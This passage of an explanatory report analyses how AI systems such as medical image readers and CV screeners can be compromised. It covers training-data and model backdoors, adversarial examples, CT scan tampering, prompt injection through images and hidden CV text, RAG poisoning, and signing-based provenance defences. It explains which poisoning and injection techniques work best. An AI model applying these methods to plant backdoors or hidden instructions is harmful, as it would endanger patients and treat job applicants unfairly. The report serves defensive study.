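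That last result is worrying for anyone who relies on benchmarks to approve a medical product. A test could still find the errors, since they appear in answers to ordinary questions, but it would have to ask about the falsified subjects, and it is hard to know which subjects those are.

The share is small, but larger than in the gibberish experiments. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as Souly and colleagues used. Alber and colleagues reported a share, so it is unclear how many false articles it would take to corrupt a much larger model. Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed's collections of research papers and abstracts, according to the article's supplement, and it is harder to post a false claim there than on a website. The finding applies most directly to systems that write medical text. A system that only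 marks CT images does not learn from articles about vaccines, but one that also drafts the radiologist's report might.

### Backdoors in ready-made models

Most vendors of CV screeners take a language model that somebody else has trained, fine-tune it on job applications and build a product around it. If the model has a backdoor, the vendor gets that too. CISA and its partners warn about this indirect route as well as about poisoned data. A single poisoned web page can count as data poisoning for the company that trained the original model and as model poisoning for the vendor that downloaded it.

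Cinà and colleagues point out that an attacker who supplies a finished model knows it must pass the buyer's accuracy check before it is used, and designs the backdoor accordingly. The buyer's test set does not contain the trigger, so the backdoor stays inactive during the test.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. In many image classifiers, most of the network turns a picture into a list of features, and a small final part uses those features to choose a label. Developers often retrain only the final part, which leaves a backdoor in the rest untouched. Even if they adjust every parameter, the backdoor may survive because their clean examples do not contain the trigger. The backdoor therefore barely affects the average loss, and training does not directly penalise it.

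Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning survives the full training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three further stages, to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and carry out tasks on a computer. The most effective trigger was a kind of file path that could easily occur in normal work, so the attacker would not need to plant anything once the agent was in use. After all three stages, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

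Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. Before the clean training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model, and they never issued the attacker's command on a separate set of ordinary computer tasks. The most effective poisoned documents were hard to filter out because they were ordinary prose that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour were far less effective.

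Clean training sometimes deactivates a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%) was enough to plant one during fine-tuning, but a later round of clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes an earlier experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the original training data had lasting effects for three of four aims. The exception was getting the model to ignore its safety rules. Souly and colleagues also saw their language-switching backdoor weaken slowly as they continued training on clean text. A vendor cannot assume that its own fine-tuning will have this effect, and it has no simple way to check without knowing the trigger.

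Vendors also download small add-on files, known as LoRA adapters, that specialise a model for a task. Very few poisoned training examples are needed to plant a backdoor in an adapter. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), five produced a backdoor that worked about 96% of the time in a model with seven billion parameters, while accuracy on the normal task held up. A smaller model from the same family needed more examples.

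An attacker with access to a trained model's weights can corrupt it without poisoning its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, which the model then repeated in its answers. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks did not suffer. Inspecting the training data would not detect this attack, because the data could be clean.

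### How far the evidence reaches hospitals and employers

Almost all of these results come from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own data and trained their own models. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already exploited expired domains in two image collections, and found none. The real incidents that Cinà and colleagues list are cruder. The best known involves Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive statements from its conversations with the public. Users corrupted Tay through what it learned from them, but this was not a hidden backdoor in a professional product. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor is noticeable only to someone who uses the trigger.

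The models were also small by current standards. Hu and colleagues tested models of up to four billion parameters and found that attacks became more successful as models grew. They expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable, but did not test them. Many developers now add another stage of training on selected, high-quality data, and nobody knows yet whether it weakens the effect of poisoned data or preserves it.

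The main obstacle to poisoning a CT reader is getting access to its training data. Anyone can put up a web page, but altering a hospital's scans takes a break-in, an insider or a dishonest supplier. Souly and colleagues say attackers might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but note that the practicality of such attacks is less well studied. The experiments described here did not involve CT readers, so the number of altered scans needed to compromise one is unknown. A manufacturer's curated dataset is easier to check than a web-scale one, but its smaller size should give the manufacturer little comfort, because each altered scan makes up a larger share of the data.

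Outsiders can influence the CV screener's training data because an employer's hiring records, though private, contain documents that outsiders wrote. An applicant controls the CV but not the rating the employer attaches to it, much as the buyer of an expired domain controls the picture but not the caption. The image experiment succeeded under that restriction, but it used 1,000 pictures. One person would struggle to submit 1,000 credible applications, though a group, or someone with a program that writes CVs, might manage it.

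### Two definitions of data poisoning

Standards bodies disagree on which of these attacks, and which data, "data poisoning" covers. ETSI's European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines it as an attack in which "malicious data is introduced into training datasets". The AI Act's description is equally narrow, but the formal definition in the CEN-CENELEC draft also covers data that a system uses or retrieves while running.

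If someone plants a false document in the store from which a CV screener retrieves job requirements, the model's parameters do not change. Under ETSI's definition, this is therefore not data poisoning, although it may fall under the broader term "adversarial attack", which covers specially crafted inputs. Under the draft's definition, it is data poisoning. The operator can repair the system by deleting the document, whereas a model trained on false data may need retraining.

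The verbs also differ. ETSI's definition requires someone to introduce malicious data, while the draft refers to an attacker who "manipulates" data. An intruder could delete every scan of a rare tumour from the training set, and the CT reader might then never learn to find that tumour. The draft's wording clearly covers this attack, but ETSI's covers it only if read loosely, because the intruder introduces no data.

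## How can manipulated inputs disrupt a system already in use?

Manipulating an input does not change the model, so the damage usually ends when someone removes that input. The difficulty of the attack depends largely on where the attacker changes the data.

| Where the manipulation happens | Example | Does the attacker need to break in? |
|---|---|---|
| At the source | An applicant writes a CV containing text that only software will read | No, the applicant submits the file like everyone else |
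| In transit | Someone alters a genuine CT scan between the scanner and the archive | Yes, into the network or a device on it, unless they already work there |
| In a store that the system consults | Someone plants a false document among the texts that the CV screener retrieves | Not if the store takes in public web pages or applicants' files; otherwise it takes a break-in or an insider |

A digital signature does not help against manipulation at the source, because the record is authentic and arrives exactly as its author made it.

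### Small changes that tip a classifier

Nolte and colleagues describe the typical adversarial example as an ordinary sample that an adversary modifies to make a model err, often in ways that people find difficult or impossible to notice. With f(x, θ) again standing for the model's output, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ, θ) ≠ f(x, θ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here δᵢ is the change to one number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, and ε limits how much any of these numbers may change. A small ε keeps the change hard to see. Researchers also use other limits, such as a limit on how many pixels may change.

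Imagine a toy CT reader that measures only two features of each spot on a scan, its brightness x₁ and its roundness x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes

s = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 5

and marks the spot as a possible tumour if s is above zero. A spot with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.7 scores 3.2 + 2.1 − 5 = 0.3, so the toy system marks it. Now let the attacker change each feature by at most 0.05. Lowering both gives 3.0 + 1.95 − 5 = −0.05, and the mark disappears. An accidental error of the same size is less likely to do this. If the brightness falls by 0.05 while the roundness rises by 0.05, the score is still 0.25.

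An attacker can lower the score of a linear model like this one by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is 0.05 × (4 + 3) = 0.35. That sum grows with the number of features, and a single slice of a CT scan has at least 512 × 512 = 262,144 pixels. If every pixel had a weight of plus or minus 0.01, and the attacker changed each one by just 0.001 in the harmful direction, the score would drop by about 2.6. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.005, because it raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others. A model can therefore do well on noisy images and still fail against an attacker, so a provider needs to test for both.

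Neural networks are nonlinear, but they often behave almost linearly over such small distances. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. An attacker without them can practise on a similar model, or submit many inputs and observe the outputs. Because the attack methods available depend on what the attacker knows, the draft standard from CEN-CENELEC covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge separately in its requirements for adversarial testing.

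A patient cannot easily use this method against the CT reader. The pattern has to reach the model almost exactly as the attacker calculated it, but the scanner's software reconstructs the image from X-ray measurements of a body, and tiny changes to what is scanned would probably not survive that process. Someone who can edit the finished file avoids this problem but first needs access to the file. A service that assesses photographs of moles taken at home would be easier to attack, because the patient supplies the file.

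### Altered scans inside a hospital network

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of tampering in transit, examined whether an intruder could access CT scans inside a hospital and whether anyone would notice if the intruder changed them.

To test whether an attacker could gain access to medical scans, researchers attached a small computer to the network between a hospital's CT scanner and its image archive, with the hospital's permission. Installing it took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and found that the scanner sent the images twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have encrypted them but did not. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The supplier of the archive software, which had over 2,000 installations, confirmed that its customers did not encrypt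 this traffic. Some old scanners and databases could not handle encryption, and some hospitals thought they did not need it because the archive had no direct connection to the internet.

The researchers trained a generative adversarial network to alter scans convincingly. This is a pair of neural networks in which one produces fakes and the other learns to recognise them. The system replaced a small block of a lung scan with either a tumour or healthy tissue, and matched the result to the surrounding anatomy. The process was fully automatic, so malware could have run it on a computer network with no outside connection.

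Three radiologists then read 80 complete lung scans from a public collection without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. The researchers had added tumours to 30 scans and removed them from another 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They thought about a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. One radiologist noticed some noise where a tumour had been, and the others reported nothing unusual.

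The researchers also tested screening software that won a major lung cancer detection competition in 2017. It failed on all 30 scans with added tumours and on 26 of the 30 with removed tumours. Mirsky and colleagues write that the software misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered, but their results table shows 56 out of 60. The software was therefore little help as a second opinion, because it relied on the same altered image as the radiologist.

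Warning the radiologists about the attack helped only somewhat. On 20 more scans, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. These figures come from the study's introduction, and *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) repeats them, but the study's results section gives 70% and 90%. The test included only five scans of each kind, so one different reading would change a rate by almost seven percentage points. In both sets of figures, removed tumours were harder to spot than added ones, presumably because healthy tissue gives a reader little reason to look again.

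The quality of the forgery mattered a lot. When the researchers pasted tumours from one scan into another, one radiologist recognised all ten fakes but also mistook three of ten genuine scans for fakes. Image generators have improved greatly since 2019, so a convincing forgery is probably easier to make now. The study was small, with one hospital network, three radiologists and one disease, and no real patient received a wrong diagnosis.

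DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already allowed scanners to sign each scan digitally, and some archive suppliers offered the feature, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any hospital use it. It is unclear how many do so today, but two recent papers suggest that weak points remain. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes images from outside radiologists reaching hospitals on unprotected discs or through servers with varying levels of protection. It also describes a newer route, in which a hospital that uses a cloud-based model sends its images to an outside company. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) considers the connection between an endoscope and such a model a realistic place to intercept video. Neither team surveyed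 hospitals, but the manufacturer of a CT reader would be unwise to assume that every scan the reader receives has travelled over a protected connection.

### Why a language model can mistake data for instructions

Prompt injection means giving a language model text that it follows as an instruction against the wishes of whoever built or runs the system. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as in a jailbreak. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a document, image or web page that the system reads later, for example by hiding a command in a CV.

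Security specialists know a similar problem from databases. In SQL injection, named after a common database language, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and a badly built site executes it. Developers can prevent this reliably by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that language models have no equivalent remedy. A developer's instruction to score a CV and the CV itself end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model repeatedly estimates

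P(next token | instruction, CV).

Both parts affect the probability in the same way. Any labels the developer puts around the CV are just more tokens, and the model may give them little weight.

Models do not separate instructions from data even in how they represent words. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and *ASIDE* (2025) points out that ordinary models use the same embedding for a token whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Training a model to give the developer's instruction priority makes it less likely to obey the CV but does not rule this out. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and calls language models "inherently confusable". *ASIDE* gives reason for slightly more optimism, since it proposes an architecture that gives data different embeddings from instructions. Models with this change separate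 the two better, although the separation is still a matter of degree.

Prompt injection also requires less skill than calculating an adversarial example. The attacker can write a sentence in plain language without knowing the model's parameters or doing any mathematics, and the same sentence may work on several models. CEN-CENELEC's draft has separate, adjacent headings for adversarial attacks and threats to generative AI, which makes sense because the two work very differently.

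### Written instructions in medical images

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, and they can read words that appear in an image. Clusmann and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, including CT, MRI and ultrasound images, photographs and microscope slides. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to ignore the lesion, either in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in an earlier image.

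| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the instructions were in tiny or very faint letters that a doctor would easily overlook. These instructions worked about as well as large, clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint letters had much less effect on the two Claude models, perhaps because those models could not read them.

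The middle column of the table shows that the models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of these conspicuous tumours even without an attack, so none of them was ready for use as a CT reader. A conventional CT reader that only marks tumours would not follow a written instruction, because it isn't trained to read text. The finding about the attack concerns products that use a general vision-language model to interpret images or draft reports.

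Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues tested four of them on 100 clips of surgical video, with tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a needle left in the patient. Without an attack, the models were right in 65% to 80% of cases. When false text appeared in the picture throughout the clip, accuracy fell to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and to between 16% and 24% for the other three. False text that appeared only briefly, near the end of a clip, still reduced the accuracy of GPT-o4-mini-high from 65% to 39%.

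The attack also worked in both directions. In clips without bleeding, text claiming that there was bleeding reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 3%. The text did not have to look suspicious, since a line resembling the device information surgeons are used to seeing on the screen also misled some models. When the models reasoned step by step, the false text distorted their descriptions of what was visible, such as the flow of blood, as well as their final answers. A doctor who checks the model's explanation might therefore find it consistent with the wrong conclusion.

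Both studies used digitally edited files. Neither tested a real object with writing on it in front of a camera or in a scanner, so it is uncertain how well the attack would work with physical objects. Changes in angle or lighting should disrupt legible words less than they disrupt a pattern of tiny pixel changes, but a patient has few opportunities to put words inside a CT image.

### Hidden text in job applications

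A PDF stores the text of a CV together with information on how to display it. Recruiters see the displayed page, while most screening software extracts the text and ignores its colour and size. Such software therefore picks up white text on a white background, which recruiters cannot see.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for hidden text in 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. Most of these contained hidden skills or work experience rather than instructions. Instructions made up 9.5% and 4.3% of the flagged cases in the two collections studied. That is roughly 140 CVs, or one in 1,400.

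The paper describes its 1% estimate as a conservative lower bound, which is doubtful. In a subset of about 62,000 CVs, the detector flagged 793. Based on manual checks of samples, an estimated 683 of those were real cases, and a second detector found 41 that the first had missed. The total of 724 is lower than the 793 flagged. However, only 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both detectors had passed were checked by hand. None contained hidden text, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so both detectors could have missed many more cases or hardly any.

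The trend is also less clear than in the paper's abstract, which reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the share of CVs with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The number of such CVs still grew in the newer collection because the total number of applications grew. Some applicants were hiding keywords as early as 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, so some of the hidden text is an old trick against keyword filters.

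Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview, but laboratory studies give some idea of its possible effect. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two models ranked ten made-up CVs for a job in IT support. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, adding one sentence to one CV moved it up by about four places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, because equally good candidates start in place 5.5 on average, so the sentence usually took the candidate to the top or close to it. Praising the candidate worked about as well on that model as telling it what to do. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, moving the CV up by 0.6 places on average, but an instruction still moved it up by 2.4.

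An instruction can move a candidate above others with more experience. In a mixed group, half of the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an instruction moved a less experienced candidate up by 6.5 places on average. If these candidates would normally fill the bottom five places, their average position would rise from eighth to between first and second. Baxi and colleagues say that weaker candidates "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, which seems an understatement for this model and instruction.

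The advantage shrinks as more applicants use the trick, because only one candidate can come first. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equally qualified candidates, it had almost disappeared once about 80% of the CVs contained the added sentence. But the trick works best when only one applicant uses it, and at the rates found in real CVs, an applicant who hides an instruction will rarely compete with another who has done the same.

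In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models rate matches between profiles and job advertisements from LinkedIn as strong, potential or none. They counted an attack as successful if the rating went up. Hiding keywords was the least effective method overall, succeeding in 7% to 23% of cases for ten of the twelve models and settings tested. Hidden text claiming that the job's requirements had changed was usually the most effective, with success rates from 33% to almost 100%. Newer models were not necessarily safer. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time with minimal reasoning and about 20% of the time with high reasoning.

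Real applicants therefore mostly use the method that did worst in this test. They may not know that other methods work better, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest another explanation. Many commercial systems sort CVs into fields and match keywords before a language model judges them, and a hidden list of skills may work better than an instruction at this earlier stage. The laboratory studies skip that stage, so their success rates may not apply to a complete product.

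Measuring an attack's success is also difficult when there is no agreed right answer. Three people with hiring experience rated 61 of the matches for Mu and colleagues and agreed on only 20, of which 19 were clear rejections. Attacks raised the models' ratings for those 19 in 42% of cases, whereas 5% of ratings were too high without an attack. This is the study's most convincing result because all three raters rejected these candidates, although 19 matches is a small sample.

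### Planted documents in a store the system consults

Many systems look up information before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, uses these to score how similar each text is to the question, and gives the language model the question and the k most similar texts. A CV screener might look up an employer's requirements for a job, and a CT reader that drafts reports might look up medical guidelines.

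*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions a planted text must meet to change the answer. It must be similar enough to the question to be among the k texts retrieved, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. These aims can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question will rank high but contain nothing false. The attack therefore builds each text from two parts, one for each aim.

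By planting five texts for each question they chose, the attackers got the answer they wanted to 97% of those questions on one dataset. They could not see the almost 2.7 million genuine texts in the store and had no access to the language model or the retrieval software. As with poisoned training data, the size of the collection offers little protection. The model reads only the k texts that the retrieval software ranks highest, so adding another million documents on other subjects would make no difference.

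*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes later attacks that need even fewer planted texts, only one per question. One version presents the correct answer as outdated. Another uses a language model to write a more general false account, so that it also affects related questions the attacker did not plan for.

The attacker in these studies knows roughly which question someone will ask. That is a lot to assume for a general chatbot, but a CV screener probably runs the same query for every applicant to a job, and anyone who has read the advertisement can guess it. The attacker must also get the text into the store. Zou and colleagues mention editing Wikipedia or making special websites to reach stores that collect public pages, and using an insider to reach a company's private store. But outsiders can add text to some private stores too. For example,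 if an employer keeps old applications in a searchable database and lets a language model answer recruiters' questions from it, every applicant has added a document to that database.

Planted documents would remain a problem even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly, because they need only contain a false statement that the model has no basis for rejecting. To that extent, the model is working as designed when it answers from the documents it receives.

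### The harm that manipulated inputs cause

The most direct harm is a wrong output for one person. A patient whose tumour has been erased from a medical image goes home without treatment, and a patient with an added tumour may have an operation they do not need. Such cases are hard to notice because one wrong result looks like an ordinary mistake, especially in CV screening, where models disagree widely even about honest applications. In tests by Mu and colleagues, one model accepted 80% of the candidates and another 20% of the same people.

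Other manipulations harm a whole group. Suppose someone plants a document in the CV screener's store saying that the employer rejects people with gaps in their employment. The screener might then mark down every parent who has taken time off, for as long as the document remains. Hidden text in CVs can also have a systematic effect, without anyone intending it. An applicant who gains four places in a ranking of ten pushes the other nine down by a total of four places. Each of them loses less than half a place on average, which none of them would notice, but over thousands of vacancies people willing to cheat gain a steady advantage.

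Manipulation can also make a system unavailable without switching it off. Mirsky and colleagues describe a form of blackmail in which the attacker alters a few scans in a hospital's archive and demands money to reveal which ones. Doctors could not safely rely on any scan in the archive until someone had checked or repeated it. Similarly, an employer that learns that many applications contain hidden text might have to stop using its screener and read the applications by hand.

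False alarms do slower damage, because staff may learn to ignore a system that keeps raising them. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 surgical video clips show bleeding. At the accuracy measured for GPT-o4-mini-high in the surgical video tests without an attack, the model would raise 8 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so roughly one alarm in five would be right. When text in the picture stated that there was bleeding, the model wrongly reported it in about half of the clips that had none. At that rate, it would raise about 495 false alarms, and even if it caught all ten real cases, only one alarm in fifty would be right. An attacker could cause false alarms deliberately and wait until surgeons stopped reacting.

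Warnings about tampering can wear people out in the same way. After Mirsky and colleagues told the radiologists about the attack, one of them wrongly suspected that a tumour had been removed from four of ten places where there had never been one. The radiologists also had little confidence in their judgements, and the researchers thought that people so likely to be wrong might prefer not to report their suspicions.

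## What does checking where data came from prove, and what does it leave open?

The radiologists who read altered CT scans could not reliably spot the forgeries, even after a warning. A computer can do better without analyzing the anatomy, by checking whether a file still matches a fingerprint of the original. This requires that someone recorded the fingerprint and that the person checking has reason to trust that record.

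### Hashes, signatures, manifests and logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. A toy version for a three-pixel image might multiply the first pixel by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 3, add the results and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Pixels of 12, 40 and 7 give 12 + 80 + 21 = 113, so the hash is 16. If someone changes the 40 to 41, the hash becomes 18.

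The toy function is useless for security because a forger can easily find another image with the same hash, such as 14, 39 and 7. A cryptographic hash function makes this infeasible. SHA-256, a common one, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values (about 10⁷⁷), and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A matching hash therefore proves that a file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier, but not who hashed it. If an intruder replaces both a file and the hash published next to it, the new file will pass the check.

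Digital signatures address this problem with a pair of keys. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, a program creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In practice, the program signs the file's hash. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this content. To learn who holds the key, recipients usually rely on a certificate, in which an authority they trust confirms the owner's identity.

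Datasets and models consist of many files, and signing each one separately would not reveal that a file was missing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a signed manifest instead. The sender hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares each result with the list. If an intruder deletes every scan of a rare tumour after the list is signed, the recipient will notice that the scans are missing because the manifest still lists them.

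A manifest describes a collection at one moment. To record its history, an organisation can keep an append-only log, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a recent hash can detect the change. If the organisation holds the only copy, it could rewrite the entry and recalculate the rest, so it helps to give copies to outsiders or publish the log. The log then proves that nobody has rewritten the record since those copies were made, but the entries may have been false from the start.

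### A CT dataset from the scanner to the training run

A scanner can sign an image as soon as the image is created. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2024), part of the medical imaging standard, calls this signature a "lifetime data integrity check" on the pixel data but does not require scanners to add it. Service or installation engineers typically install the signing key on the scanner. The 2026 edition also describes a signature by the technician or physician, who might log in with a smart card. Archives that claim to follow DICOM's signature-handling rules must protect stored images against tampering and check signatures "wherever possible".

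The scanner's signature will often no longer be valid when an image reaches the CT reader's manufacturer. The signature covers the image's identification numbers and details of the equipment as well as the pixels, so it becomes invalid if the hospital replaces those numbers to protect patients' privacy, even though the picture is the same. The hospital therefore has to check the scanner's signature before anonymising the images, then sign the anonymised copies itself.

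A complete chain might look like this:

| Handover | Who signs | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner to hospital archive | The scanner; optionally the technician or physician | The archive |
| Hospital to manufacturer | The hospital, on a manifest of the anonymised scans | The manufacturer, before it adds them to its database |
| Manufacturer to labelling firm and back | The manufacturer, on the scans; each labeller, on their own labels | The labelling firm, then the manufacturer |
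| Database to training run | The data team, on the dataset and every later change | The training software |
| Training run to release | The training system, on a record that links the dataset to the model | The manufacturer's release team |

Several of these steps follow the joint guidance from CISA and its partners. The recipient should sign a dataset when it arrives, and whoever revises the data should sign the revision. If the data team permanently crops or flips a scan, it should store the result as a new entry and document the change. Before each training run, the manufacturer should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should abort the run and audit the whole database.

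*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what the final record could contain, including hashes of the datasets, the version of the training code, the software environment and the hash of the finished model. Because the signature covers the model's hash, nobody can present the record as belonging to another model. If the manufacturer later learns that a hospital sent altered scans, it can look up which models it trained on them.

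### A language model from its publisher to the vendor

The CV screener's vendor downloads a language model from a model hub, a website that hosts models from many publishers. CoSAI advises the publisher to sign the model as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. The hub should verify the signature after the upload. The vendor should first check that its own policy allows the signer, then verify the signature after the download and again just before loading the model. Once the vendor fine-tunes the model, the publisher's signature no longer matches. The vendor then signs the new version, and whoever runs the screener verifies the new signature.

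CoSAI says that the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is "completely eliminated" by signing. That is fair if the vendor checks the signature, but a hub could still offer an old version with a known flaw and a valid signature.

Publishers also often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings (*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, 2026). A template determines how the software presents each CV to the model, so an attacker who edits it can alter the rankings without changing the weights. Signing the whole release prevents this, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

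Compression creates another gap. Many people run a quantized model, a smaller copy that stores each parameter with fewer bits, and this copy often comes from someone other than the original publisher. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. The copy's maker could sign it, but the signature would only prove who made it, and a dishonest maker could add a backdoor before signing.

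Part of the problem is that the file format has no field for recording the software environment. When Liu and Tsai supplied two details that the publishers had left out, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. A vendor can avoid the whole problem by downloading the signed original and doing the compression itself.

### Three changes and what a manifest catches

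**Someone alters a scan after the manifest is signed.** A hospital signs a manifest that lists a scan's toy hash as 16. On the way to the manufacturer, an intruder changes a pixel from 40 to 41. The manufacturer calculates a hash of 18, compares it with the listed 16 and rejects the scan. If the intruder also changes the hash in the manifest to 18, the hospital's signature no longer matches the manifest. The intruder could sign the false manifest with their own key, but this works only if the manufacturer accepts any valid signature without checking whose it is.

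**Someone alters a scan before it is signed.** Now the intruder sits between the scanner and the archive, as in the hospital that Mirsky and colleagues tested, and the scanner does not sign its scans. The hospital hashes the altered scan, writes the hash, 18, in the manifest and signs it. The manufacturer also calculates 18, so every check succeeds. Signing at the scanner would have caught this intruder, but not someone who had already compromised the scanner's software. The checks also succeed if an employee relabels tumours as healthy and signs the revision, although the signature will help to identify the employee later.

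Nikon's Z6 III could sign its photographs to show where they came from, but in September 2025 a user, Adam Horshack, got it to sign a picture from a different camera without breaking any cryptography. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes how he copied the picture onto the Z6 III's memory card and used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black one, after which the camera signed the result as its own.

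**An image changes between listing and download.** A public collection lists an image's web address, and the domain's new owner replaces the image before the manufacturer downloads it. If the collection's curator hashed the original when listing it, the manufacturer can compare the hashes and discard the substitute. Without that hash, the manufacturer could still hash the image on arrival and sign a manifest, but this would only reveal later changes to the attacker's image. Hash checks also reject images that the website has merely compressed again. A developer who turns the checks off because they discard too many harmless images loses this protection against substitution.

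Provenance checks can show where data came from and that nobody has changed it since a certain point, but not that it was true or harmless at that point. CoSAI says that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), likewise says that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The checks still have practical value, because attackers who can no longer change data along the way have to get in before the first signature, and investigators have fewer places to look.

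### What CISA and its partners recommend

The May 2025 guidance has no legal force. It groups the risks into the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives. Its ten general practices cover provenance as well as ordinary security measures such as encryption, access control and secure deletion.

CISA and its partners advise organisations to use authoritative data where possible, check it before taking it in and log its path through the system. They also advise organisations to consider asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify formally that these contain no known compromised data. Limiting the certificate to known compromises makes it much less useful, because a supplier could sign it in good faith for a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

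The guidance recommends signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers. This matters for medical data because a hospital may need to rely on a signature for decades. The guidance also recommends an append-only, signed database, but notes that organisations sometimes have to delete old material. A hospital can do both if the database contains only hashes and the scans are stored separately, because deleting a scan then doesn't break the chain of hashes.

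Trusted infrastructure includes a "zero trust" network, which checks every request, even those from inside the organisation. The guidance also recommends secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that shield data from other software during processing. These measures help because a hash can reveal that someone changed a stored scan but cannot stop a compromised training program from changing the scan after the check.

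For web data, the guidance suggests that curators attach a hash to every item they list and download the items again from time to time to look for changes. Sites such as Wikipedia could copy articles in random order or hold back edits for review before a snapshot, so that an attacker cannot time a malicious edit. Pages scraped from the open web have no earlier version to hash, so the guidance suggests trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. It advises organisations without the resources to check such data not to use it for now. However, repetition is weak evidence for a medical claim, because false medical claims spread widely even without an attacker's help.

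Drift has less to do with provenance, because the new data may be authentic. CISA and its partners suggest that gradual changes are probably drift and abrupt changes are probably an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a new scanner can also cause an abrupt change. A good log helps by showing when the new scanner's images started to arrive.

### What the ETSI standard requires

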